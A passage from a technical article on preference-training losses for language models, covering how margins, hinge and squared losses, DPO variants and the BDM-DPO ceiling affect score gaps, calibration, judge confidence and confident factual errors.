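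$$g^* = \log\frac{(2p-1)+\sqrt{(2p-1)^2+4p(1-p)e^{-2m}}}{2(1-p)e^{-m}}.$$

With the hinge loss, by contrast, the best gap is exactly *m* for every *p* between one half and one. While *g* is between −*m* and *m*, increasing it lowers the majority's loss and raises the minority's at the same rate per annotator, so the total loss falls. Beyond *m*, the majority's loss stays at zero while the minority's keeps rising, so the total rises.

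The squared loss, (*g* − *m*)², pulls the score gap *g* towards the margin *m* for annotators who prefer the first response and towards −*m* for those who prefer the second. If a fraction *p* of annotators prefer the first, the average loss is smallest when the gap is the weighted average of the two targets, (2*p* − 1)*m*.

| Loss | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | Sigmoid of the gap at p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
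|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, no margin | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Logistic, m = 1 | 0.73 | 1.43 | 0.81 | 3.10 | 5.59 |
| Hinge, m = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared, m = 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

All four losses favour the answer that most annotators prefer. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that convex losses agree on which answer to favour (the sign of the prediction) but can differ drastically in the size of the prediction.

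### Which gaps give a probability

Only the plain logistic loss gives a gap that the sigmoid converts correctly. The gaps from the logistic loss with a margin and from the squared loss also contain the probability, but each needs its own conversion:

$$p = \frac{\sigma(m+g)}{\sigma(m+g)+\sigma(m-g)} \quad\text{(logistic with margin)}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{g}{m}\right) \quad\text{(squared)}.$$

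Putting in 1.43 and 0.4 gives 0.70 in both cases. The hinge loss has no such conversion, because its best gap is the same for a 51% majority as for a 99% majority. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise classifies the logistic and squared losses as recovering the probability and the hinge loss as failing to recover it.

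*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) shows that converting a loss's scores to probabilities with any conversion other than its own gives inconsistent probabilities. *Compatibility and Exclusivity of Loss Functions under Statistical Optimality* (2025) shows that, for smooth decreasing losses and sufficiently rich data, two losses with different conversions never share an optimal scoring function. A developer who changes the margin therefore has to change the conversion too. Dividing all the gaps by one constant corrects for the margin only roughly, because a margin of 1 multiplies the best gap by 1.8 at *p* = 0.6 but by 1.4 at *p* = 0.9.

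This distortion affects some language-model losses and not others. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes ODPO and SimPO in one form, a logistic loss with a target margin subtracted. With SimPO's setting of γ = 1.6, the best gap for a 70% preference is 1.94, which the sigmoid would convert to 87%. DPO's reference gap doesn't cause this distortion, because the reference gap changes sign when the label does. It shifts the policy's best log-probability gap but leaves the best gap between implicit rewards at log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Margins that vary with each annotator's rating, as in Llama 2, are harder to correct for, because the best gap then depends on the ratings as well as on *p*.

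Even the plain logistic loss can't always reach the best score gap for every pair. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* points out that for any three answers A, B and C, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. The first two preferences require a total gap of 1.69 between A and C, which implies that 84% prefer A to C. No set of scores fits all three preferences, and the best compromise predicts 64%, 64% and 76%. A larger model would not help, because the limitation comes from giving each answer a single score.

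Some losses are more resistant to wrong labels, but the preference probability can't be recovered from the gap they produce. Nishimori and colleagues study symmetric losses, for which ℓ(*g*) + ℓ(−*g*) is constant. One is the sigmoid loss, σ(−*g*), which is minimized on average by an infinite gap, whatever the size of the majority. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the average of a symmetric loss becomes 1 − 2ε times its original value plus a constant, so the flips don't move its minimum. In a test with handwritten digits, where the model had to score the larger digit higher, flipping 40% of the labels cut accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. Accuracy with the hinge loss fell to 57.6%, so a loss can prevent the probability from being recovered without being any more robust.

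### Unanimous labels

If every annotator prefers the first answer, the average plain logistic loss is −log σ(*g*), which no finite *g* minimizes, as An and colleagues note. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* gives the same result for DPO's implicit rewards. IPO addressed this weakness.

With a margin *m* subtracted from the gap *g*, the logistic loss still has no minimum at a finite gap, because −log σ(*g* − *m*) keeps falling as *g* grows. If the gap were the only parameter, it would eventually grow with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so doubling the number of steps would add about 0.7. Late in training, the margin would make the gap larger by about *m*. The hinge and squared losses, by contrast, reach their minimum at a gap of *m*.

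In practice, gaps stay finite because training ends and because the model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so a contrary label on one pair also affects similar pairs. An and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2)*g*² to their own loss so that its minimum is at a finite gap. They compare this with weight decay, KL penalties and early stopping. Added to the plain logistic loss with λ = 0.1, the penalty would limit the gap for a unanimous pair to about 1.6. It would also shrink the gap for a 70% preference from 0.85 to 0.58, which lowers the predicted preference to 64%. The penalty depends only on the size of the gap, so it shrinks correct gaps as well as those that have grown too large.

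### Margin Matching Preference Optimization

A developer who knows how much better one answer is can put a finite gap into the label itself. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace the hard label with a target probability *t*:

$$t = \sigma(\gamma d), \qquad L = -t\log\sigma(g) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-g).$$

The score gap *g* is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, *d* is the difference between their quality ratings, and γ converts ratings into score units. The scores can come from a reward model or be DPO's implicit rewards. The loss stops widening the gap at *g* = γ*d*, where the weight *t* − σ(*g*) reaches zero. Soft labels in distillation also stop the gap from widening at a finite value.

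With γ = 1.1, if a pair's ratings differ by 1, the best gap is 1.1 and the target confidence is 75%. If the gap were 3, the loss would push it back down toward 1.1 with a weight of 0.20.

The quality of the target depends on γ, which Kim and colleagues tuned for accuracy on validation pairs. On the same dataset, UltraFeedback, they chose 2.2 for a two-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for a seven-billion-parameter model. When two answers differed by one point in rating, the first model's target was therefore a 90% preference for the better answer and the second's was 75%. At most one of these can be the rate at which people would choose that answer.

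A finite target can also be too large to limit the model's confidence much. Kim and colleagues' human dataset, SHP, scores Reddit answers by their votes, and in a quarter of the training pairs the scores differ by at least 27. With γ = 0.3, those pairs have a best gap of at least 8.1 and a target above 99.9%, which is almost a hard label.

#### Results from 2024

The training runs used the small open models of the time.

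| Model and training data | MT-Bench: DPO / margin matching | RewardBench: DPO / margin matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 6.09 / 6.10 | 59.4 / 62.3 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 7.40 / 7.53 | 73.0 / 75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 7.41 / 7.58 | 71.8 / 72.7 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 5.13 / 5.57 | – |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.49 / 7.23 | – |

Margin matching showed its clearest gains on SHP, where the preferences come from noisy human votes. It improved the larger Gemma model, which scored 6.84 before preference training, while DPO made it worse. The gains on UltraFeedback are harder to trust. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with tied ratings and trained with DPO, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Such a small change in the data should have little effect, so scores probably vary between runs by more than the 0.13 points that separate DPO and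 margin matching. Kim and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to report.

Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On RewardBench's collection of older human preference data, it was 0.198 for the seven-billion-parameter DPO model and 0.097 for the margin-matching one. The margin-matching model was also more accurate on this data (67.7% versus 58.3%), so part of the improvement in calibration may come from better ranking rather than more suitable confidence.

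Individual examples fit the theory better. For two SHP answers with 142 and 140 votes, the DPO model was 96% confident in the preferred answer and the margin-matching model was 69% confident. For two answers with 66 and 14 votes, the DPO model was 24% confident in the preferred answer and the margin-matching model was 91% confident.

In the third pass through the data, DPO's average gap on validation pairs rose sharply while its MT-Bench score fell. Margin matching kept a moderate gap, and its score improved. Reward models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Ordinary training did slightly better when they picked the best of 16 answers, but margin matching led by 0.04 to 0.12 points when they picked from 256. A reward model is more likely to overrate a bad answer when it scores more of them, so keeping the gap moderate should matter more with 256 answers.

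#### Constant and variable soft labels

Label smoothing is a simpler way to get a finite gap. It gives every pair the same target probability, 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.1 the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, whether the preferred answer is slightly or much better. In Kim and colleagues' tests, DPO with smoothing of 0.1 or 0.2 scored 7.12 on MT-Bench, while plain DPO scored 7.40.

Later experiments have not strengthened the case for constant smoothing. Nishimori and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped and set the smoothing to the true flip rate. The resulting model had a win rate of 54.4%, compared with 55.5% for plain DPO and 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. However, Zhou and colleagues later found in distillation experiments that soft labels based on a teacher's ratings beat hard labels. This supports varying the target with the quality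 difference, though the experiments tested the idea on reward models and not Kim and colleagues' full method.

### A margin ranking loss for a judge's confidence

A ranking loss can also train confidence directly. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) study when a human would agree with a language model's judgement of which of two answers is better.

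Jin and colleagues build on a 2025 method by Jung, Brahman and Choi, which accepts a judgement only if the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the comparison to a stronger judge. The method tests thresholds on human-labelled examples, starting with the highest, and stops before the possible rate of disagreement with the human labels becomes too high. This works only if the judge agrees with humans more often when it is more confident. Jin and colleagues found that this is sometimes not the case, for instance when Llama3-8B judges comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

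Their remedy is a small neural network that estimates confidence. They prompt the judge with different sets of example preferences from five simulated annotators and record the probability it gives to one of the answers each time. The network turns these probabilities into a confidence *C* between 0 and 1. Each training pair consists of one judgement that a human agreed with and one that a human disagreed with, and the loss asks for the former to have the higher confidence by a margin *m*:

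$$L = \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\frac{C_{\text{agree}} - C_{\text{disagree}} - m}{0.1}\right)\right).$$

With five examples per annotator, there are up to 155 possible sets, and the method runs the judge with each one for every new comparison. The simulated-annotator method needs only five runs.

#### The generalisation bound

Jin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often the network misorders new pairs. With *n* independent training pairs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

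$$P(\text{misordered}) \le \hat P(\text{gap} < m) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\Phi + \log(3n/\delta)}{m^2(n-1)}}\right).$$

The first term is the share of training pairs that fall short of the margin. The second is a complexity term containing Φ, which grows with the network's depth, width and weights.

The proof adds random noise to the weights. If the noise changes each confidence by at most *m*/4, the gap between any two changes by at most *m*/2, so pairs separated by *m* keep their order. A wider margin tolerates more noise, so the weights need less precise values and the network is less able to memorise its training pairs. Raising *m* therefore shrinks the complexity term but increases the number of pairs that miss the margin. The paper's introduction states the effect on complexity backwards, but the theorem and the discussion after it agree on the direction given here.

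The bound can guide design but is too loose to estimate error. With 5,000 training pairs and weight matrices of norm 1, the complexity term exceeds 1 even at *m* = 1, and no probability can exceed 1. The training pairs are also not independent, because Jin and colleagues built the 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 examples.

#### The adaptive margin and its results

No single margin suits every dataset, so the training procedure adjusts *m* during training. It adds a simplified complexity term, β‖W‖/*m*, to the ranking loss, where ‖W‖ measures the overall size of the weights. It then alternates between updating the weights with *m* fixed and choosing the *m* that minimises the sum. The margin grows when most pairs are easy to separate, because widening it then adds little to the ranking loss, and shrinks when agreement is noisy.

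The table compares three sources of confidence. "Misordered" is the share of test pairs in the wrong order with Mistral-7B as the judge. "Success" is the share of 1,000 random splits in which at least 85% of the accepted judgements matched human ones. Those judgements came from a chain of three judges that starts with Llama3-8B.

| Dataset | Misordered: simulated annotators / no margin / adaptive | Success: simulated annotators / no margin / adaptive |
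|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 41.8% / 38.7% / 33.9% | 90.8% / 93.4% / 94.8% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 39.9% / 38.4% / 32.9% | 46.9% / 37.9% / 51.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 32.3% / 28.2% / 27.4% | 90.2% / 90.8% / 92.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 40.3% / 39.7% / 35.7% | 73.6% / 75.4% / 79.2% |

The adaptive method had the lowest rate of misordered pairs with all five judges that Jin and colleagues report, 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points below the same network trained without a margin. Better ranking made the guarantee fail less often, but the thresholds still met their target of succeeding in at least 90% of splits in only two of eight settings, counting a second chain that starts with Mistral-7B.

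It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the margin, because the complexity term penalises large weights too. With the published β of 0.0001, a weight norm of 10 and an average pair weight of 0.3, the best margin would be only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues varied β but did not compare the adaptive margin with a fixed one or with a weight penalty alone. With Mistral-7B as the judge, raising β to 0.01 gave a worse ranking than omitting the complexity term on three of the four datasets.

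The loss depends only on the difference between two confidences, so training does not tie either value to a frequency. A confidence of 0.8 from this network therefore does not mean an 80% chance of agreement. After training, the threshold test uses human labels to relate confidence to the frequency of agreement.

### RankMixup and underconfidence

An image-classification study shows what can happen when a margin on confidence is too large. Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, start from mixup, a technique that blends two training images into one. A blend of a cat and a dog is harder to classify than either original, so a classifier should be less confident about it. Alongside the ordinary classification loss, they train with

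$$L = \max(0,\; C_{\text{blend}} - C_{\text{original}} + m),$$

where *C* is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, for a ResNet-50 classifier on two image datasets. The figures in brackets are after temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by one constant chosen on validation images.

| Margin | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
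|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 (1.09) | 1.49 (1.49) |
| 2 | 1.01 (0.84) | 1.70 (1.70) |
| 3 | 2.12 (0.93) | 1.54 (1.54) |
| 4 | 3.12 (1.67) | 2.37 (1.77) |
| 5 | 13.13 (0.48) | 2.42 (1.48) |

Without the ranking loss, the calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 3.75, mostly because such classifiers tend to be overconfident. A margin of 2 reduced it to 1.01. Larger margins further reduced overconfidence but steeply increased underconfidence, and at a margin of 5 the classifier's confidence was far below its accuracy.

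The published formula can't fully explain these numbers. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so no pair could satisfy a margin above 1, and every such margin would give the same gradient. The experiments probably used scores with a wider range.

In a preference loss, the gap between two answers measures confidence, so a larger margin inflates confidence. The margin has the opposite effect in RankMixup, where the gap is between the confidences for two images and the classifier can widen it by becoming less sure of the blended one. Noh and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to this, and the results suggest that the underconfidence spread to ordinary images. At a margin of 5, rescaling with a single constant cut the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 13.13 to 0.48, the lowest figure in the table, so the confidences were mainly on the wrong scale. Larger margins also reduced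 classification accuracy, which rescaling could not restore.

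## Confident factual errors and a ceiling on the margin

A preference loss acts on the gap between two answers, but a user usually sees only one and needs to know whether to trust it. Language models often state false facts while giving their own words a very high probability. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to losses that widen the gap without limit, and they propose capping the gap.

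### Five models before and after post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with preference training or other reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 12,509 factual questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and 9,758 from the quiz dataset TriviaQA.

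They measure confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 give a confidence of 0.956. A wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95 counts as a confident error. Two annotators checked 500 of these and confirmed 493 as factual mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy: base / tuned | Confident errors: base / tuned | Increase | Share of confident answers that are wrong: base / tuned |
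|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% / 41.6% | 97 / 1,366 | 14× | 4% / 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% / 37.9% | 50 / 1,768 | 35× | 3% / 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 45.6% | 38 / 596 | 16× | 3% / 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% / 47.6% | 56 / 560 | 10× | 3% / 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% / 43.4% | 104 / 2,061 | 20× | 4% / 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Confident correct answers also became about two to four times as common, so the chance that a confident answer is wrong rose by a smaller factor, between 3 and 10. That increase is still serious, because answers with at least 95% confidence should be wrong at most 5% of the time. All five base models meet this standard, but none of the tuned models do.

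The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Another table in the same paper lists 92 confident errors for Qwen3-8B before post-training and 924 after, a tenfold increase rather than a 35-fold one.

These errors are hard to catch afterwards. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each affected question, 68.4% of the errors were stable, with the model repeating the same false name. They tried five defences that need no retraining, such as asking the model to check itself. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

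### The chat template

An instruction-tuned model normally receives a question inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a plain prompt without the template to find out how much it contributes.

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, plain prompt | Share of added errors that the plain prompt removes |
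|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Dropping the template removes about half of the added errors for Mistral and well over half for the other two models, so the figures don't support their conclusion that changes to the model's weights explain most of the increase. The weights clearly matter too, since without the template the tuned models still make 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. However, this comparison is imperfect because the base models' prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples, and the plain prompt had neither.

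On multiple-choice questions, changes to the weights affect calibration far more than the template does. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. Post-training raised the calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and adding the template raised it by another 2.7. The question format may explain why the two studies differ, because a template can change how a model words a free answer but has less effect when the answer is a single letter.

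### Fine-tuning and preference training

Huang and colleagues tested each checkpoint of Tülu 3 to find which stage of post-training did the damage, which comparing only the base and final models can't show. Tülu 3 is an open version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers released the model after every stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The first-token logit gap is the difference between the two highest logits when the model picks the first token of its answer.

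| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | First-token logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 1.26 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 1.47 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 1.78 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 2.02 |

Fine-tuning quadrupled the number of confident errors, the largest proportional increase of any stage. DPO added the most errors, 363 of the 789 new ones, compared with 195 for fine-tuning and 231 for RLVR. Confidence also rose in the two stages that don't use preference pairs, so a preference loss can't be the only cause. Each stage also had its own training data, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

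The same test is misleading for Zephyr, a DPO-trained descendant of Mistral-7B. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fine-tuned model had started answering in full sentences, which lowers the average token probability because a sentence can be worded in many ways. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

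Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by using a measure that ignores wording. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Among closely related Mistral checkpoints, the DPO model was markedly miscalibrated, more so than the base and fine-tuned models. This is stronger evidence against DPO than the Zephyr counts.

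Their explanation is that cross-entropy loss rewards a model for matching an answer's probability to its chance of being right, while DPO's loss does not. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and gets 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its cross-entropy loss, so training with that loss tends to remove the overconfidence if the model can easily learn the correction. DPO's loss instead measures how well the model predicts which of two answers people prefer.

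### Whether a wider gap means more confidence

Huang and colleagues give a different theoretical argument. DPO's logistic loss always decreases as the gap *g* between the two implicit rewards grows. When a question is about a fact the reference model hasn't learned, that model assigns both answers about the same probability. They argue that training then has to create the gap by raising one token's logit far above the others, until that token's probability approaches 1.

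A large log-probability gap between two answers doesn't mean the model is confident in the preferred one. Suppose a model gives two names a probability of 1% each and spreads the other 98% over many alternatives. If training cuts the rejected name to 0.01%, the gap grows from 0 to 4.6, even if the preferred name stays at 1%. A gap of 4.6 would mean 99% confidence in the preferred name only if the two names were the only possible answers. Training can even lower both probabilities, as it did in Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run.

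The squeezing effect is a more plausible explanation of how a wider gap could lead to overconfidence, because it favours the model's most likely answer, which may be false on an obscure question. But it doesn't fully explain the results, because almost none of the test questions were in the training data. A check against the 3,000 preference pairs that Huang and colleagues used in their own training runs found one shared question. For the explanation to hold, the extra confidence would have to spread from chat prompts to unrelated facts, and only experiments can show whether it does.

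### BDM-DPO and its ceiling

The proposed remedy, Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO (BDM-DPO), limits the gap that the loss can see:

$$L_{\text{BDM}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\min(g,\,c)\bigr), \qquad c = M_0\exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\log|V|}\right).$$

Here *c* is the ceiling and *H*<sub>ref</sub> is the entropy of the reference model's first-token probabilities. This entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and log |*V*| when all |*V*| tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. With the main settings, *M*<sub>0</sub> = 3.8 and γ = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

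Once a pair's gap exceeds the ceiling, the minimum returns *c*, which doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. The pair then has no gradient, just like a pair that has met its target in a hinge loss. The table compares gradient weights for a ceiling and a hinge target of 3.5.

| Score gap | DPO | BDM-DPO, c = 3.5 | Hinge, m = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |
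| 3.4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Below the ceiling, BDM-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO. Above it, BDM-DPO only removes the small updates on pairs that the model already separates well. Those updates can add up when training repeats the same pairs many times. BDM-DPO doesn't pull wide gaps back as IPO does, and it never raises a pair's weight as a target margin would.

In practice the ceiling hardly varies. Mistral-7B-Instruct has an average first-token entropy of 0.91 on the factual questions, and log |*V*| is 10.4 for its vocabulary, so the typical ceiling would be about 3.5. An entropy of 3 lowers it only to 2.8. This may be why a constant ceiling did almost as well as the varying one in a trial with 2,000 questions. Plain DPO produced 153 confident errors, the constant ceiling 142, and nine versions of the varying ceiling between 138 and 143.

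The ceiling also doesn't act directly on the first-token logit gap. Huang and colleagues describe BDM-DPO as capping that gap at 3.8, which is also the value of *M*<sub>0</sub>, but the match looks like a coincidence. In the trial, doubling *M*<sub>0</sub> from 2 to 4 raised the average first-token gap only from about 3.31 to 3.34.

### Results over one epoch and ten

The main experiment trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for ten epochs. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

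| Epoch | Confident errors: DPO / BDM-DPO | Reduction | Accuracy: DPO / BDM-DPO | Calibration error: DPO / BDM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 / 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% / 47.6% | 0.282 / 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 / 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% / 47.5% | 0.324 / 0.291 |
| 5 | 2,045 / 1,610 | 21.3% | 45.8% / 47.5% | 0.354 / 0.298 |
| 8 | 2,409 / 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% / 47.6% | 0.391 / 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 / 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% / 47.6% | 0.410 / 0.363 |

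The headline reduction of 35.3% compares BDM-DPO with a DPO model trained for eight epochs on the same 3,000 pairs. Stopping DPO early could avoid most of the added errors, since one epoch added only 15 to the starting count. BDM-DPO's best result, 1,480 errors after ten epochs, is 9% fewer than DPO made after one epoch. The ceiling did prevent long training from reducing accuracy, which is useful when nobody knows in advance when to stop.

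After one epoch, the ceiling's benefit is small and uncertain. Across four starting models, it reduced confident errors by 2.4% to 10.8%. The paper reports what seems to be the same one-epoch Mistral comparison twice, with errors falling from 1,630 to 1,591 in one place and from 1,641 to 1,580 in another, a reduction of either 39 or 61. Raising β has a similar effect to the ceiling. With β = 0.2, plain DPO made 1,595 confident errors and BDM-DPO made 1,593.

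Calibration error also rose under the ceiling, from 0.279 to 0.363, even though accuracy stayed the same and confident errors fell. If these figures are right, the model became more overconfident in answers below the 95% threshold, which the count of confident errors excludes. But an appendix table gives a calibration error of 0.362 for a one-epoch BDM-DPO model with the same accuracy and number of confident errors as the model without the ceiling, which would mean that calibration error barely rose.

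Results were mixed for the other model families. For a fine-tuned LLaMA model, a second epoch of training increased confident errors from 102 to 132 with DPO and from 91 to 94 with BDM-DPO. On Qwen3-8B, DPO caused no runaway growth in the first-token gap, and BDM-DPO made about 3% more confident errors than DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's high initial uncertainty. But under their theory, high uncertainty should make the problem worse, because the risk lies in questions on which the reference model is uncertain.

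### Other evidence on confidence after preference training

According to several papers, preference training can make a model overconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to "preference collapse", in which a model learns to favour one kind of response too strongly and does the same on multiple-choice questions, choosing one option whether or not it is right. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model recognised 67.8% of its own errors before DPO and only about 45% afterwards, although its accuracy had improved.

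The most controlled comparison gives a less clear result. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO (a reinforcement learning method). The last column shows how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct answer more confident than wrong one |
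|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 80.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 87.9% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 78.5% |

DPO lowered the calibration error, contrary to what the Alignment Paradox would suggest. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to higher accuracy, but if confidence had stayed the same, the 3.1-point gain in accuracy would explain only about two thirds of it. But DPO made confidence slightly worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The starting model was already overconfident after reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO would do to a well-calibrated model. Supervised fine-tuning corrected most of the existing miscalibration, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' account of cross-entropy.

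Preference training can also make a model more cautious. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the DPO checkpoint of OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, made more factually supported claims than the fine-tuned checkpoint before it and refused more often.

The choice of pairs probably explains some of these differences. *LoVeC* (2025) describes DPO training on pairs in which the preferred answer states a confidence that matches the facts. This reduced the overconfidence of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while supervised fine-tuning for the same purpose left it severe. A logistic loss with no ceiling on the margin can therefore improve stated confidence if the preferred answers are better calibrated. Weighting pairs by uncertainty can also help. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that it lowered calibration error compared with DPO, with the largest improvement among the most confident answers.

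A finite target for the gap, however, doesn't reliably keep confidence down. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) used IPO's loss to train models to state a confidence that matches their token probabilities. Those probabilities were meant to be a fixed standard, but they rose in two of the three models.

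## Whether a margin guarantees correct ranking

Developers who train with any of these losses hope that a lower loss will mean fewer misordered pairs. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue that this isn't guaranteed for neural networks unless the loss contains a target margin. They prove a negative result for the plain losses and a favourable bound for losses with a margin. Both results are correct, but they don't establish that a margin is necessary, and older work on search rankings contains cases where a margin doesn't help.

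### Consistency for a limited class of models

A loss is consistent if getting close to the lowest achievable loss also means getting close to the lowest achievable ranking error. Older theory let the model be any function at all, which no real network can be. Mohri and Zhong therefore compare a model with the best one in its own class, such as all networks with a certain architecture. They look for a continuous function Γ, starting at Γ(0) = 0, such that

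$$\text{excess ranking error} \le \Gamma(\text{excess loss})$$

for every model in the class and every possible distribution of preference pairs. "Excess" means the amount above the best model in the class. With Γ(*t*) = 2*t*, for example, a model whose loss is within 0.01 of the best would misorder at most 2 percentage points more pairs than the best model does. The full definition also has correction terms for classes in which no single model is best on every pair. They vanish when the data contain only one pair.

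### A pair that no model can separate

The negative theorem applies to model classes that meet three conditions. First, for every ε > 0, there are two answers whose scores no model in the class can separate by more than ε. The intended example is two near-synonyms. Second, the class includes a model that gives every answer a score of zero. Third, for each pair of answers, the class includes a model that orders them correctly.

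Suppose ε is 0.01 and the data consist of this one pair, always with the same label. The best model reaches a gap of almost 0.01 and a logistic loss of 0.688. The all-zero model has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but Mohri and Zhong count it as misordering the pair because they break ties in favour of the answer listed first, which here is the rejected one. Even without a tie, a model that gets the order backwards by 0.01 has a loss of 0.698, which is also close to the best.

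As ε shrinks, the excess loss goes to zero while the ranking error stays at 100%, so no continuous Γ with Γ(0) = 0 can bound the ranking error in all of these cases. Any valid Γ must be at least 1 everywhere, which guarantees only that the ranking error is at most 100%, and that is true of every model.

### The bound for a loss with a margin

If Φ(*g*) is the plain loss at a gap of *g*, the loss with a target margin of *m* is Φ(*g* − *m*). A misordered pair has a gap of zero or less, so its loss is at least Φ(−*m*). The share of misordered pairs therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by Φ(−*m*).

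Mohri and Zhong split this ratio into two parts. If one model in the class is best on every pair and orders them all correctly, their bound is

$$\text{ranking error} \le \frac{L_m - L_m^*}{\Phi(-m)} + \frac{L_m^*}{\Phi(-m)},$$

where *L*<sub>m</sub> is the trained model's average loss and *L*<sub>m</sub>* is the lowest average loss in the class. The first part is the excess loss times 1/Φ(−*m*). The second is the approximation gap, the price of asking for a margin that the class may be unable to reach. *L*<sub>m</sub>* cancels when the parts are added, so the bound is the simple ratio again.

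For the logistic loss, Φ(−*m*) = log(1 + e<sup>m</sup>). The table assumes a class whose models can separate answers by at most 5, and a trained model whose loss is 0.1 above the best.

| Target margin | Factor 1/Φ(−m) | Approximation gap | Upper limit on misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 0.010 | 15.4% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.014 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.042 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.138 | 15.8% |
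| 10 | 0.10 | 0.501 | 51.1% |

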